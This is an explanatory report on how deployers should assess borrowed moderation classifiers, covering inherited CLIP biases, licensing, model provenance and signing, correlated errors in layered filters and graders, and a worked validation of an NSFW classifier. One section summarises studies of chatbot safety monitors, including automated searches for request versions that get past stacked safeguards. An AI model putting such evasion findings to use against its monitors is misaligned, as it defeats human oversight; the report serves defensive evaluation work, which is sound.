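The figure of 94 may be too high, because the checker also relies on CLIP and could have the same associations. The test also used a smaller CLIP encoder than LAION's detector uses. But the detector's only input is CLIP's embeddings, so a deployer has good reason to test it on ordinary photographs of well-known women.

Classifiers can also inherit faults through labels. According to *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024), Yahoo's NSFW model labelled NudeNet's training images. NudeNet's developers then trained it further on their own data. Wolfram's *"NSFWImage" (Built-in Classifier)* is also based on Yahoo's model. A deployer could easily mistake NudeNet and Wolfram's classifier for unrelated products.

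### What the licence permits

A deployer of NVIDIA's filter needs to check the terms for NVIDIA's software, LAION's small network and OpenAI's CLIP. NVIDIA's pages on the filter cover none of these terms. The copy of LAION's repository includes a licence file, but it may not have the current terms.

A supplier may also describe an intended use narrower than the licence allows. Hugging Face's *CLIP ViT g 14 laion2B s12B b42K*, the card for a later CLIP model, cites OpenAI's description of CLIP as a research output. That description may not be a legal restriction, but it is a reason not to assume that OpenAI tested CLIP for use in a product.

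The detector's training images came largely from LAION-400M. LAION released the metadata for its later dataset, LAION-5B, under a permissive licence, but it doesn't own the copyright in the images and strongly advises against using the dataset in end products. A deployer's lawyers would have to decide whether any limits on the training data affect a model trained on it.

Some classifiers are published without licence terms. Replicate describes the Stable Diffusion checker as open source on the same page that lists its licence as unknown. The licence section for one NSFW video classifier on Hugging Face breaks off after one word and continues with "a comprehensive README template for your NSFW video detection AI model", apparently because someone pasted in a template and never finished it.

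### How models lose their identity on public hubs

Anyone can copy a model on a public hub such as Hugging Face, change it and publish it again under a similar name. Most people do this for ordinary reasons, such as making a model run on a phone, but test results for the original may not apply to the copy.

A file hash helps to tell copies apart. It is a short string calculated from a file's contents, like a fingerprint. Changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different hash. But two files with different hashes can behave almost identically, and the same file can behave differently in different software:

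| What somebody did | Does the model file's hash match the original? | Can verdicts change? |
|---|---|---|
| Uploaded the same file under another account | Yes | Not because of the file |
| Converted the model to another format | No | Usually only very slightly |
| Compressed the weights | No | Yes, mainly near the threshold |
| Retrained the model | No | Yes |
| Ran the same file in different software | Yes | Yes |

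On Hugging Face, one user has duplicated another account's NSFW classifier and added a converted version. Hugging Face's *Clip-nsfw* offers an image encoder as a 351 MB file and as an 88.4 MB file, which stores each weight in about one byte instead of four. Rounding the weights like this could move a score from 0.49 to 0.51. Running the same weights in a different program can also change the scores. According to its documentation, a version of Yahoo's model on GitHub produces noticeably different output on different software systems.

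A copy doesn't receive corrections made to the original. If LAION replaced a faulty file in its own repository, the user's copy on Hugging Face, which is already more than two years old, would stay the same.

Account names are also weak evidence of who published a model. On a hub that lets people register an abandoned name, a new owner could publish a different model at the old address. A product that downloads its classifier by name would then install the new model without any change to the product's code. Deployers can't spot the substitution by looking at the file, because a model is an "uninspectable collection of weights" (Google, 2025).

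### Revisions, hashes and signatures

The simplest protection is to pin a revision. Hubs keep a history of each repository and give every change an identifier, so a deployer can set its software to download one particular revision instead of the newest. This keeps the file the same on every machine, but doesn't establish who made it. The deployer should also keep its own copy in case the owner deletes the repository.

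NVIDIA's filter downloads the weights the first time somebody uses it and then stores them. NVIDIA's documentation doesn't mention a pinned revision or a hash for the download. If the file at the download address changed, two computers set up a month apart could run different detectors.

A deployer can check a file directly by comparing its hash with the expected one. Hugging Face displays hashes for large files, as on its *NSFW-API* page. In IQA-PyTorch's *Source code for pyiqa.archs.clip_model*, the download address of each CLIP file contains a hash, which lets the software check that it received the right file. The deployer needs to get the expected hash from a source it trusts, because anyone who can replace a file may also be able to replace a hash on the same page.

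A cryptographic signature ties the hashes of a model's files to a publisher. The publisher's software hashes each file and signs the hashes with a secret key. The deployer's software recalculates the hashes and checks them against the signature. The check fails if the files or the signature has changed.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has a standard for this, OpenSSF Model Signing. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced software that can sign models of any format and size. Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue. Those signatures don't help with LAION's detector, because NVIDIA's filter fetches the detector's weights from LAION.

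A deployer also has to know whose signature to expect. The example commands in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* have the user enter the publisher's claimed identity and the login service used to verify it. A stranger who re-uploads LAION's detector could sign the copy under their own name, and the signature would be valid but would prove only that the stranger signed it.

A signature proves where a model came from, but not that it works well. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) slightly overstates the case by describing signing as confirmation that a model is exactly what its creators intended. The creators can still sign a model after uploading the wrong file or training on bad labels. Signing LAION's detector would not reduce the number of women it wrongly flags.

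### Bills of materials and model cards

An AI bill of materials lists what a system is made from. For NVIDIA's filter, it would include NVIDIA's software, LAION's small network, OpenAI's CLIP encoder and the training images, with a version and hash for each where possible. The list would be most useful when somebody found a fault. When Leu and colleagues published their audit, a company with such lists could have searched them for LAION's detector. Without them, its staff would have had to know that NVIDIA's filter contained it.

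A bill of materials can repeat its supplier's mistakes. If a supplier doesn't know whether it used 242,000 images or 682,000, a deployer can't rely on the number it lists. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry coalition on AI security, presents signing as a step towards tamper-proof records of such information. Signing a record would show who made the claims and that nobody had altered them since, but the claims could still be wrong.

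Of these remedies, only a model card is meant to describe how well a model works. It should identify the exact version that the supplier tested, because a card that names only "CLIP-based NSFW Detector" could refer to several files. The card can give a hash for a downloadable model or a dated snapshot name for a hosted one.

### The dispute over child-safety model cards

Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019, and most of the roughly two million models on Hugging Face now have some documentation. Suppliers of CSAM classifiers didn't publish model cards until OpenAI did in November 2026.

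François and colleagues had argued for such cards on practical grounds in April. They want suppliers to report error rates separately for photographs and AI-generated images, and by age, gender, skin tone and region. A safety team that knows its classifier is weak on certain images can send more of them to human reviewers. A card would also show whether a classifier merely combines a nudity detector with an age estimator, a design that can miss abuse if the child's face isn't visible. They add that a lack of technical transparency has halted several child-safety programmes in the EU.

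One of suppliers' three main reasons for withholding details is that the law limits who can hold the test images, so there is no shared benchmark and outsiders can't check suppliers' results. François and colleagues reply that a card can describe imperfect tests and their limits. They also propose closed test servers run by trusted bodies such as NCMEC. A supplier would submit its model and receive results by group and image type, without access to the images. OpenAI's card shows that a supplier can publish results under current law, although OpenAI had a partnership with NCMEC that a smaller company might not be able to get.

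Suppliers also worry that offenders will use published weaknesses to avoid detection. François and colleagues answer that offenders find weaknesses anyway, and that a product shouldn't depend on one classifier. Their answer is convincing for broad figures, such as recall by age group, which deployers need and offenders can't do much with, but less so for fine detail. Software companies can often fix a published flaw quickly, but retraining a classifier on restricted data may take much longer. Suppliers could publish the broad figures and share the rest privately with deployers they have vetted.

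The third reason is liability, which François and colleagues don't address. A supplier that publishes a low recall for one group of children has put in writing that it knew about the problem. OpenAI took that risk when it published its results by race. Its competitors have less reason to follow while suppliers are few and switching is expensive, because a deployer that wants a model card can't easily go elsewhere.

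## Do layered filters, and tests graded by them, share the same errors?

Layered filters often share the same errors, and so do tests graded by them. François and colleagues argue that a product shouldn't depend on one classifier, and many deployers add a second filter, hoping it will catch what the first one misses. How much it catches depends on whether the two filters miss the same items. The same problem affects tests in which one classifier grades a system that another classifier filters. If the grader and the filter are the same model, the test can't find any of the filter's misses.

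### The arithmetic of a second filter

Suppose two filters each miss 10% of unsafe items, and the product blocks anything that either one flags. An unsafe item gets through only if both filters miss it. If their misses are independent, that happens 1% of the time. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, it happens 5.5% of the time. For miss rates *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub> and a correlation *ρ*:

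share missed by both = *m*<sub>1</sub>*m*<sub>2</sub> + *ρ* × √(*m*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *m*<sub>1</sub>) × *m*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *m*<sub>2</sub>))

If two filters each miss 10% of unsafe items and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the probability that both miss an item is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055. Out of 1,000 unsafe items, the first filter misses 100. The second catches 90 of those if the misses are independent, but only 45 if the correlation is 0.5.

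The second filter also adds false alarms. If each filter wrongly flags 1% of safe items, and these errors are independent, the pair wrongly flags 1.99%. In a million items, 1,000 of them unsafe, the second filter adds about 9,900 false alarms. That is 110 for each extra unsafe item it catches if the filters' misses are independent, and 220 if the correlation between misses is 0.5.

### Two measurements of the overlap

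*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) tested seven monitors that check requests to a chatbot. Four were guard models, including Llama Guard 3 and gpt-oss-safeguard. The other three read the chatbot's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a request. Karne set each monitor's threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts, then ran the monitors on 647 harmful requests, each in three wordings. The overlap figures cover the 344 requests that the chatbot refused in one wording and answered in another.

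Individual monitors missed between 153 and 321 of the 344 requests. Karne then tightened the thresholds so that each pair together flagged at most 1% of the harmless prompts, and compared the number of requests both monitors missed with the number expected if their misses were independent. Fifteen of the 21 pairs had more shared misses than expected. The largest gap was for WildGuard and Qwen3Guard, which both missed 203 requests when 180 were expected, a correlation of at least 0.33. The median gap was only 10 requests.

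False alarms were a bigger obstacle than overlapping misses. When each monitor kept its own threshold for a 1% false-positive rate, the pairs flagged 1.5% to 1.9% of harmless prompts. The best pair missed 108 requests, while gpt-oss-safeguard, the best single monitor, missed 153. But at the pair's false-positive rate of 1.8%, gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed only 116. When Karne held the pairs to 1%, the best one missed 163, and all seven monitors together missed 184. Even with fully independent misses, the best pair would have missed 149, only four fewer than gpt-oss-safeguard alone. Averaging two monitors' scores, instead of blocking when either flagged, reduced misses for 13 of the 21 pairs but increased them for the other eight, including every pair with Llama Guard 3. With averaging, only one pair beat gpt-oss-safeguard.

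A chatbot's own refusals are another layer, and the monitors' catches overlapped with those too. Every monitor caught a larger share of the requests the chatbot refused than of those it answered. In the wording that the chatbot answered most often, Llama Guard 3 caught 26% of the refused requests and 4% of the answered ones. A benchmark's recall figure counts catches of both refused and answered requests, so it overstates what the monitor adds to the chatbot's refusals.

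Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open chatbot. These included a guard model, two classifiers that read the chatbot's activations, and an instruction that encourages refusals. For each of 100 harmful requests, software searched for a version that would get past each safeguard. They ran the whole search three times.

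In the 15 pairs of safeguards that didn't include the guard model, most of the overlap in failures came from the requests, not from anything the safeguards had in common. The correlation between failures ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, but repeated runs of the search with no safeguards also correlated with each other at 0.62. After the team allowed for how easily the unprotected chatbot answered each request, the average correlation between safeguards fell from 0.585 to 0.171.

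These correlations can't go into the formula above because each safeguard faced a different version of the request. Karne cites an earlier version of the paper, which described the safeguards as failing on the same inputs. The current version corrects this. When Alotaibi and Ahmed ran all the safeguards on the same 800 prompts, two of the safeguards had a correlation of exactly 1 because neither blocked anything.

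The combined safeguards did worse than separate tests of each one predicted. For the six safeguards other than the guard model, the separate tests predicted harmful answers to 47% of the requests. Together the six let through 57%, compared with 65% for the best one alone. The full stack of seven refused 83% of 100 harmless prompts written as counterparts to the harmful ones, compared with a predicted 60%. Some of the safeguards altered the prompt or the chatbot's instructions, which changed what the others had to judge. Filters that only read the same text and block it wouldn't interact this way, but a deployer with a mixed stack has to test it as a whole.

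Neither study covers image filters, and both used deliberately difficult requests, so the overlap in ordinary traffic could be larger or smaller.

### Why filters might err together

The clearest cause of shared errors is a type of harm that none of the filters checks for. If two image filters look only for sexual content, we can predict without an experiment that both will pass nearly every violent picture.

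A shared base model is a likely cause of shared errors, but the evidence is indirect. Of the five dedicated image classifiers that Qu and colleagues tested, all except NudeNet use CLIP. The other four would therefore all struggle with pictures that CLIP can't tell apart, but this is inferred from their design rather than measured.

The closest measurements of how shared training data and shared suppliers affect errors come from general language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. In a set of 349 models, those from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on their errors. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when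 they came from different companies.

The 60% figure doesn't carry over to safety filters, because a safe-or-unsafe decision has only one possible wrong answer. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) used a measure closer to the correlation in the formula. On 568 forecasting questions, the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. The paper suggests overlapping training data as one possible explanation but doesn't test it.

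Two filters with nothing in common can still miss the same items if some items are harder than others. Suppose 80% of unsafe items are easy and each filter misses 2% of them, while 20% are hard and each filter misses 42%. Each filter then misses 10% overall. If their misses are independent within each group, both filters miss 0.8 × 0.02² + 0.2 × 0.42², or about 3.6% of unsafe items, instead of the 1% expected if their misses were independent overall. A deployer can reduce the overlap by choosing a second filter with a different base model and different training data, but the overlap caused by differences in difficulty will remain.

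### When the filter grades its own work

Suppose an image generator makes 1,000 pictures, 200 of them unsafe. A filter with 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate blocks 160 of the unsafe pictures and 40 of the safe ones. The product releases the other 800 pictures, of which 40 are unsafe, so the true unsafe rate is 5%.

If the deployer grades the released pictures with the same classifier and threshold, the classifier flags none of them, because it has already passed them all. The measured unsafe rate is then 0%, and the 40 misses count as successes. The 40 safe pictures that the filter blocked also look like correct decisions.

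A different grader with the same recall and false-positive rate does better, but the result depends on how far its misses overlap with the filter's:

| Grader | Unsafe pictures found (of 40) | Safe pictures wrongly flagged (of 760) | Reported unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The filter itself | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| A different model, independent errors | 32 | 38 | 8.75% |
| A different model, misses correlated at 0.5 | 16 | 38 | 6.75% |

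In the last row, both models miss the same 24 of the 200 unsafe pictures (12%, from the formula for two filters). The grader therefore finds only 16 of the filter's 40 misses, even though its recall on all unsafe pictures is 80%.

Kim and colleagues found a similar effect when they used one language model's answers to grade other models. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the grading model, especially those from the same company, because a wrong answer was marked right whenever the grading model had given the same one.

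### Q16 and NudeNet as graders

Research on safer image generators often uses the classifiers Q16 and NudeNet as graders, despite their uneven accuracy. *RespoDiff* (2025) counts a picture as inappropriate if either one flags it, and cites papers from 2023 and 2024 as precedent. *Beyond the Safety Tax* (2025) uses the same rule and also cites earlier work. Using the same graders makes papers easier to compare, but a kind of picture that both classifiers miss could go uncounted in many papers.

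False alarms can build up as well. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) grades ten pictures for each of 4,703 prompts, and one of its measures is the share of prompts with at least one flagged picture. If each safe picture had an independent 1% chance of being wrongly flagged, almost 10% of prompts that produced only safe pictures would count as unsafe.

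Grading becomes circular when a method also uses the grader to steer the image generator. The generator can then score well by making pictures that the grader passes, including unsafe ones that it misses. Three recent papers used NudeNet in this way and then checked their results with other graders:

- *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) used NudeNet both to guide the generator and to grade it. A second NSFW classifier gave somewhat different scores but still favoured the paper's method.
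- *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing* (2026) calls this double use of NudeNet a "circular dependency" and adds two general vision-language models as graders.
- *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained its generator on scores from NudeNet and OpenAI's moderation service, then graded it with Q16. The ranking of methods stayed the same.

The results of the first and third papers are good evidence that the methods' advantage isn't just due to NudeNet's errors. They are weaker evidence about how many unsafe pictures remain, because the methods' ranking can stay the same even if every grader misses the same tenth of the pictures. Deployers need to know the actual rate, although the ranking may be enough for a researcher choosing between methods.

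### Perspective as label-maker, filter and grader

In text research, a single tool, Perspective, often did all three jobs. For their 2026 paper on its closure, Hartmann and colleagues surveyed 241 papers that used or studied it. Eighteen were critiques, and 83 evaluated Perspective itself. The other 140 used it as a measuring instrument: 50 to study online discussion, 29 to filter training text for language models, and 61 to evaluate language models.

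Researchers used Perspective's scores as labels to train new toxicity classifiers and to teach language models to avoid toxic text. They then graded the results with Perspective, or with benchmarks that Perspective had labelled. Developers also used Perspective to remove "toxic" text from language model training data, and Perspective later scored models trained on the remaining text.

Suppose Perspective wrongly flags many harmless sentences containing the word "gay". The developer removes them from the training data, and the finished model rarely writes such sentences. Perspective then gives the model a good toxicity score, partly because the model has learned to avoid harmless text that Perspective would flag. Hartmann and colleagues argue that this kind of filtering leaves models worse at understanding the communities whose writing it removes, and that grading the models with Perspective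 can't reveal the damage.

Human labels can expose such errors. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study of political incivility in tweets by members of the US Congress, in which Perspective's F1 score against human judgements was at most 0.33 at any threshold. The score was low partly because Jigsaw built Perspective to measure toxicity, not incivility.

The survey shows how widely researchers used Perspective, but Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't quantify how much error the loop added. They also point out that Perspective's faults are well known partly because Jigsaw published so much about it, so its closed competitors may be no better.

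They set out ten requirements for a replacement:

| Requirement | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility | A record of the model, dataset and metric behind each result, with a version that others can cite |
| Validity | A statement of what the tool measures and where that stops applying |
| Contextuality | Scores that take account of the speaker, the target and the earlier conversation |
| Uncertainty | Scores that reflect how far people agree, not how confident the model is |
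| Multilinguality | Separate tests and results for every language |
| Independence | Open-source software that no vendor controls, kept separate from the systems it evaluates |
| Transparency | Weights, training data and labelling rules that outsiders can audit |
| Legitimacy | A definition of toxicity worked out with the affected communities, with disagreements on record |
| Accountability | Continuous independent audits, with published findings and fixes |
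| Sustainability | Funding from several institutions, so that one withdrawal can't end the service |

Seven of these requirements apply to any measuring tool. Uncertainty and legitimacy matter when people disagree about what the tool should measure, and only contextuality is specific to abusive language. Some of the requirements have drawbacks. For example, scoring text in context means collecting more personal data about speakers and their targets. Hartmann and colleagues don't estimate what the whole system would cost.

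They find that no existing classifier meets both of the first two requirements, although they overlook OpenAI's dated snapshot when they criticize the company. Detoxify, which they describe as the most used open alternative, was trained on datasets that Jigsaw, the developer of Perspective, published for competitions. A team that replaced Perspective with Detoxify would therefore still be grading with much the same definition of toxicity.

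Hartmann and colleagues released an archive of 5.9 million Perspective scores covering 77 public datasets. They advise using the archive only for historical comparison and using human labels for new evaluations where possible. Training a replacement on these scores would pass Perspective's errors on to the new tool.

### Getting a score that can find the misses

The simplest remedy is a grader that was not used to filter or train the system. It should have a different base model and different training data, and the deployer should check it against human judgements before relying on it. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* compared classifiers on 400 human-labelled pictures and adopted the one that matched the labels most often.

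A language model may refuse to grade some of the worst content. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, the main grader declined to judge 240 of 8,003 responses, and a second grader found 167 of those 240 harmful. Treating the refusals as "safe" would have lowered most safeguards' measured failure rates by 7 to 9 percentage points. *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing* counts a picture as unsafe whenever GPT-4o declines to score it, which could overstate the share of unsafe pictures. Having a person grade the refused items avoids both errors.

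People can also label a random sample of all the pictures the product released, not just those a grader flagged. In the example with 800 released pictures, a sample of 200 would contain about ten unsafe ones, which would put the true rate at roughly 3% to 9%.

If the deployer knows the grader's error rates, it can correct the reported figure. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. With recall *r* and false-positive rate *f*:

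true unsafe rate = (reported rate − *f*) ÷ (*r* − *f*)

For the independent grader in the example, this gives (8.75% − 5%) ÷ (80% − 5%) = 5%, the true rate. For the grader whose misses overlap with the filter's, the same error rates give (6.75% − 5%) ÷ 75%, or 2.3%, less than half the true rate. This grader finds 80% of unsafe pictures in general but only 40% of those that got past the filter. Replacing 80% with 40% in the formula gives 5% again, so the deployer has to measure the grader's error rates on released pictures.

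Lee and colleagues show that a grader's error rates measured on one set of data stay valid on another if its mistakes depend only on whether an item is really right or wrong. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found cases where this fails. When one language model graded two others on biology questions, the difference between the share of correct answers it marked correct (*r*) and the share of wrong answers it marked correct (*f*) was 0.38 for one model and 0.09 for the other. Correcting one model's score with error rates measured on another can make the better model appear worse with high confidence. The smaller the difference between *r* and *f*, the more the correction formula magnifies any error in them.

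Measuring the error rates also requires human labels, which may be more useful for estimating the unsafe share directly. If staff labelled 100 safe and 100 unsafe released pictures to measure the error rates, the corrected estimate of 5% would still be uncertain by at least 5 percentage points either way. If they instead labelled 200 released pictures chosen at random and counted the unsafe ones, the uncertainty would be about 3 points either way. This would also be much less work, because they would have to look through about 2,000 released pictures to find 100 unsafe ones.

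The formula can't correct a test that uses the filter to grade its own output. On the released pictures, the filter's recall and false-positive rate are both zero, so the calculation becomes zero divided by zero.

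## How should a deployer validate a borrowed classifier?

A deployer should test the classifier on a labelled sample of its own traffic, including items the classifier passed, before letting it block anything. For example, the greeting-card company from earlier now generates pictures for its customers' cards and wants to screen them with an open NSFW classifier. The classifier gives each picture a score from 0 to 1 and comes with a suggested threshold of 0.5. The whole test takes about 40 hours of labelling. The company and all its numbers are invented.

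The company first pins the model's revision and checks the file's hash, so that it tests the same file it will use.

### Write the rules first

A deployer should write its own policy before it reads the classifier's list of categories. Otherwise it would be tempted to forbid whatever the classifier happens to detect. It should then check each rule against the classifier.

| The company's rule | Does the classifier cover it? | What the company does |
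|---|---|---|
| No sexual acts or exposed genitals | Yes | Tests the classifier on this rule |
| Swimwear, breastfeeding and painted nudes are fine | It may flag them | Counts these flags as false positives |
| No gore | No | Adds OpenAI's moderation endpoint, which checks images for violence |
| No hate symbols | No, and OpenAI's endpoint checks only text for hate | Screens prompts and relies on user reports |
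| No sexual images of children | Not as a separate category | Uses dedicated CSAM tools |

The classifier covers one of the four prohibitions. Without the table, the company might have called its pictures "moderated" and checked no further. The system card for ChatGPT Images 2.0 describes a similar change in OpenAI's own testing, from raw taxonomy matching to evaluation that is closer to the product.

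The company also decides in advance to reject the classifier unless it is confident that recall is at least 60% and the false-positive rate is below 2%. If it set these limits after seeing the results, it would probably find a reason to accept whatever it got.

### Sample what the classifier passed

A deployer can test a borrowed classifier by having it score content without blocking any, which is often called a shadow test. *SafeChat* (Pereira, 2025) describes one that the delivery company DoorDash ran on an outside image-moderation service. The service scored every image for two weeks, and people then reviewed the flagged images and a sample of the unflagged ones. DoorDash rejected the service because it produced too many false positives.

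DoorDash then tried another model on a curated set that included images the first service had got wrong, and most of the earlier false positives disappeared. That comparison is biased towards the new model, because almost any different classifier will correct some of the first service's mistakes, and the set leaves out many images that only the new model gets wrong. A fresh sample of traffic would be a fairer test.

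A shadow test doesn't protect anyone, so a company that already has a filter should leave it on during the test. It should also run the new classifier on the pictures that the old filter blocks. Otherwise, the sample will lack many of the unsafe pictures that the new classifier is supposed to catch.

The card company generates 100,000 pictures in the two weeks, and 2,000 of them score 0.5 or more. Labeling only those 2,000 would take the least work and give the precision, but it couldn't reveal any misses, because every miss is among the other 98,000.

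DoorDash has had this problem with text. In a 2026 talk, also called *SafeChat*, Pereira describes how a small in-house model passed abusive messages that used abbreviations. A language model later in the pipeline might have recognized the abuse, but it only received messages that the small model had flagged. The team learned about the misses when incidents reached its safety staff.

Complaints can't replace a sample, because people mostly complain about the worst cases. DoorDash first trained its small model on messages from reported incidents, and Pereira says the model's outputs were almost binary. Its training data contained very bad messages and harmless ones, with little in between.

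A random sample would include very few misses. If about one picture in 80 is unsafe, 2,000 random pictures would contain about 25 unsafe ones. The company therefore divides the pictures into four bands by score and labels a random sample from each, taking a larger share of the high-scoring bands, where most of the unsafe pictures are.

Before anyone opens a picture, the company needs a plan for what to do if reviewers find child sexual abuse material (CSAM). US law requires online services to report apparent CSAM once they know about it. OpenAI advises developers to register beforehand with the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) or a local hotline, and to write down who reviews reports and how to escalate urgent ones. The company should also remove account names from the sample and check that its privacy terms allow staff to look at customers' pictures.

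### Label everything twice

Two people label all 2,000 pictures without seeing the scores or each other's answers. They agree on 1,920, or 96%. That sounds excellent, but most of the pictures are obviously safe, so two careless people would also agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Each person called 13.5% of the pictures unsafe. At that rate, they would agree 76.6% of the time by chance (1.8% both "unsafe" and 74.8% both "safe"). They agreed 96% of the time, so kappa is (0.96 − 0.766) ÷ (1 − 0.766), or 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement. UnsafeBench's annotators, who judged images against 11 broad categories, had a kappa of only 0.47.

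The 80 disagreements can show where the policy is unclear. If half of them are about lingerie, the policy needs a sentence on lingerie, and the two people should then label those pictures again. A third person settles any disagreements that remain.

People label less reliably when they are tired. Pereira's team avoids backtests of more than about 1,000 examples because people started giving arbitrary answers when it tried more. The card company therefore spreads the work over several days and repeats some pictures to check whether each person still gives the same answer.

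Safety ratings also depend on who does the rating. *Bias and Reliability in AI Safety Assessment* (Niu, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) analysed 36,400 safety ratings of AI-generated conversations. Asian raters had a detection rate of 39.1%, compared with 28.7% for White raters. In simulations, diverse teams of eight to ten people reached a reliability of more than 70%, compared with 62% for smaller, homogeneous teams. The teams differed in both size and diversity, so these figures don't show which helped more. A company with three employees can't assemble such a team, but it could ask a few outsiders to judge the disputed pictures.

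### Turn the labels into error rates

Here are the results:

| Score | Pictures | Labelled | Unsafe among those labelled | Pictures each label stands for | Estimated unsafe pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1 | 600 | 200 | 160 | 3 | 480 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 1,400 | 300 | 90 | 4.7 | 420 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 8,000 | 500 | 15 | 16 | 240 |
| Below 0.2 | 90,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 90 | 90 |
| Total | 100,000 | 2,000 | 266 | | 1,230 |

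The classifier flagged 250 of the 266 unsafe pictures in the sample, which looks like a recall of 94%. This is wrong, because the company deliberately labelled too many high-scoring pictures. It has to give each label a weight equal to the number of pictures it stands for:

estimated unsafe pictures in a band = pictures in the band × (unsafe labels ÷ all labels in the band)

After reweighting, the classifier flagged about 900 of 1,230 unsafe pictures, so recall is 73%. The company can do the same calculation for other thresholds:

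| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision | Unsafe pictures missed | Safe pictures flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 39% | 0.1% | 80% | 750 | 120 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 1.1% | 45% | 330 | 1,100 |
| 0.2 | 93% | 9.0% | 11% | 90 | 8,860 |

Some of these estimates are much more precise than others. At a threshold of 0.5, the 95% interval for precision is about 41% to 49%, and for the false-positive rate about 1.0% to 1.2%. Recall is far less certain because only one of the 1,000 pictures sampled from the lowest band was unsafe. The true rate in that band could be anywhere from almost zero to 0.56%, so its 90,000 pictures could contain anywhere from two unsafe ones to about 500. Even if the estimates for the other bands were exactly right, recall could be anywhere from 55% to 79%.

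The company wants to be confident that recall is at least 60%, so it labels another 4,000 pictures from the lowest band and finds four more unsafe ones. The estimate for the band is still 90 unsafe pictures, but the range narrows to between 29 and 210, which puts recall between 67% and 77%. The real range is a little wider because this calculation still treats the other bands as exact, but the classifier passes.

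Someone should recheck every "unsafe" label in the lowest band. In the first round, one mistaken "unsafe" label there would have added 90 pictures to the estimated unsafe total, compared with three in the top band.

### How many items are enough?

A classifier that misses none of the unsafe items in a test could still have a true miss rate above zero. If its miss rate is *m*, the chance that it misses none of *n* unsafe items is (1 − *m*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of *m* at which that chance falls to 5%, which is roughly 3 ÷ *n*. After a test with no misses, the miss rate is probably below 1% if the test included 300 unsafe items, or below 6% if it included 50.

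Only the unsafe items count towards *n*. At the card company's prevalence of 1.23%, a random sample would need about 24,000 pictures to include 300 unsafe ones.

Comparing two groups takes more items still if the difference is small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between recalls *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs roughly this many unsafe items from each group:

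*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)] ÷ (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. Rodriguez and colleagues highlighted a racial gap in OpenAI's CSAM classifier of about 85% against 61%. Detecting a gap that large takes about 50 unsafe items per group, while detecting a gap between 90% and 85% takes a little under 690 per group.

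Suppose one in five of the card company's unsafe pictures shows a man. To find 690 unsafe pictures of men by random sampling, the company would have to label about 280,000 pictures, more than five weeks of its entire output. Sampling by score would reduce the work, but weighting the results would add uncertainty. A small company can realistically find out whether a classifier fails badly for a group, but it can't rule out a modest gap.

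### Choose the threshold from the costs

The suggested threshold of 0.5 doesn't take account of what a mistake costs this company. Suppose a picture has a probability *p* of being unsafe. Passing it has an expected cost of *p* × the cost of a miss, and flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × the cost of a false positive. Flagging is the cheaper choice if:

*p* > cost of a false positive ÷ (cost of a false positive + cost of a miss)

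The company can't look up how bad each mistake is, so it has to decide how many customers it would annoy to avoid printing one obscene card. If the answer is 20, it should flag any picture whose probability of being obscene is above 1 ÷ 21, or 4.8%.

The company should compare 4.8% with the share of labelled pictures that are unsafe in each score range, rather than with the classifier's raw score, which may be badly calibrated. About 30% of pictures scoring between 0.5 and 0.8 are unsafe, so it should flag them. Only 3% of those scoring between 0.2 and 0.5 are unsafe, so it should let them through. The supplier's threshold is therefore reasonable for this company.

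A children's publisher with the same traffic might consider a miss 50 times as bad as a false positive. It would then flag any picture with more than a 2% probability of being unsafe, so it would lower the threshold to 0.2. Lowering the threshold makes sense if a company considers a miss more than about 32 times as bad as a false positive, because the change wrongly flags about 32 safe pictures for each extra unsafe one it catches. But that figure is based on only 15 unsafe pictures out of 500, so the true ratio could be from 19 to 58. A company whose ratio falls within that range should label more pictures from this band before it decides.

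Human review makes the choice easier. The card company automatically blocks the 600 pictures that score 0.8 or more and holds the 1,400 between 0.5 and 0.8 for a person to check. That is 100 pictures a day, or about half an hour's work at 20 seconds each. If the reviewers make no mistakes, wrongful blocks fall from 1,100 to 120, though customers must wait for the held pictures. DoorDash similarly uses scores to choose a response. It censors a swear word and delivers the rest of the message, blocks an insult, and after a threat also lets the person threatened cancel the order for free.

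As with any new threshold, the company then checks its choice on newly labelled pictures.

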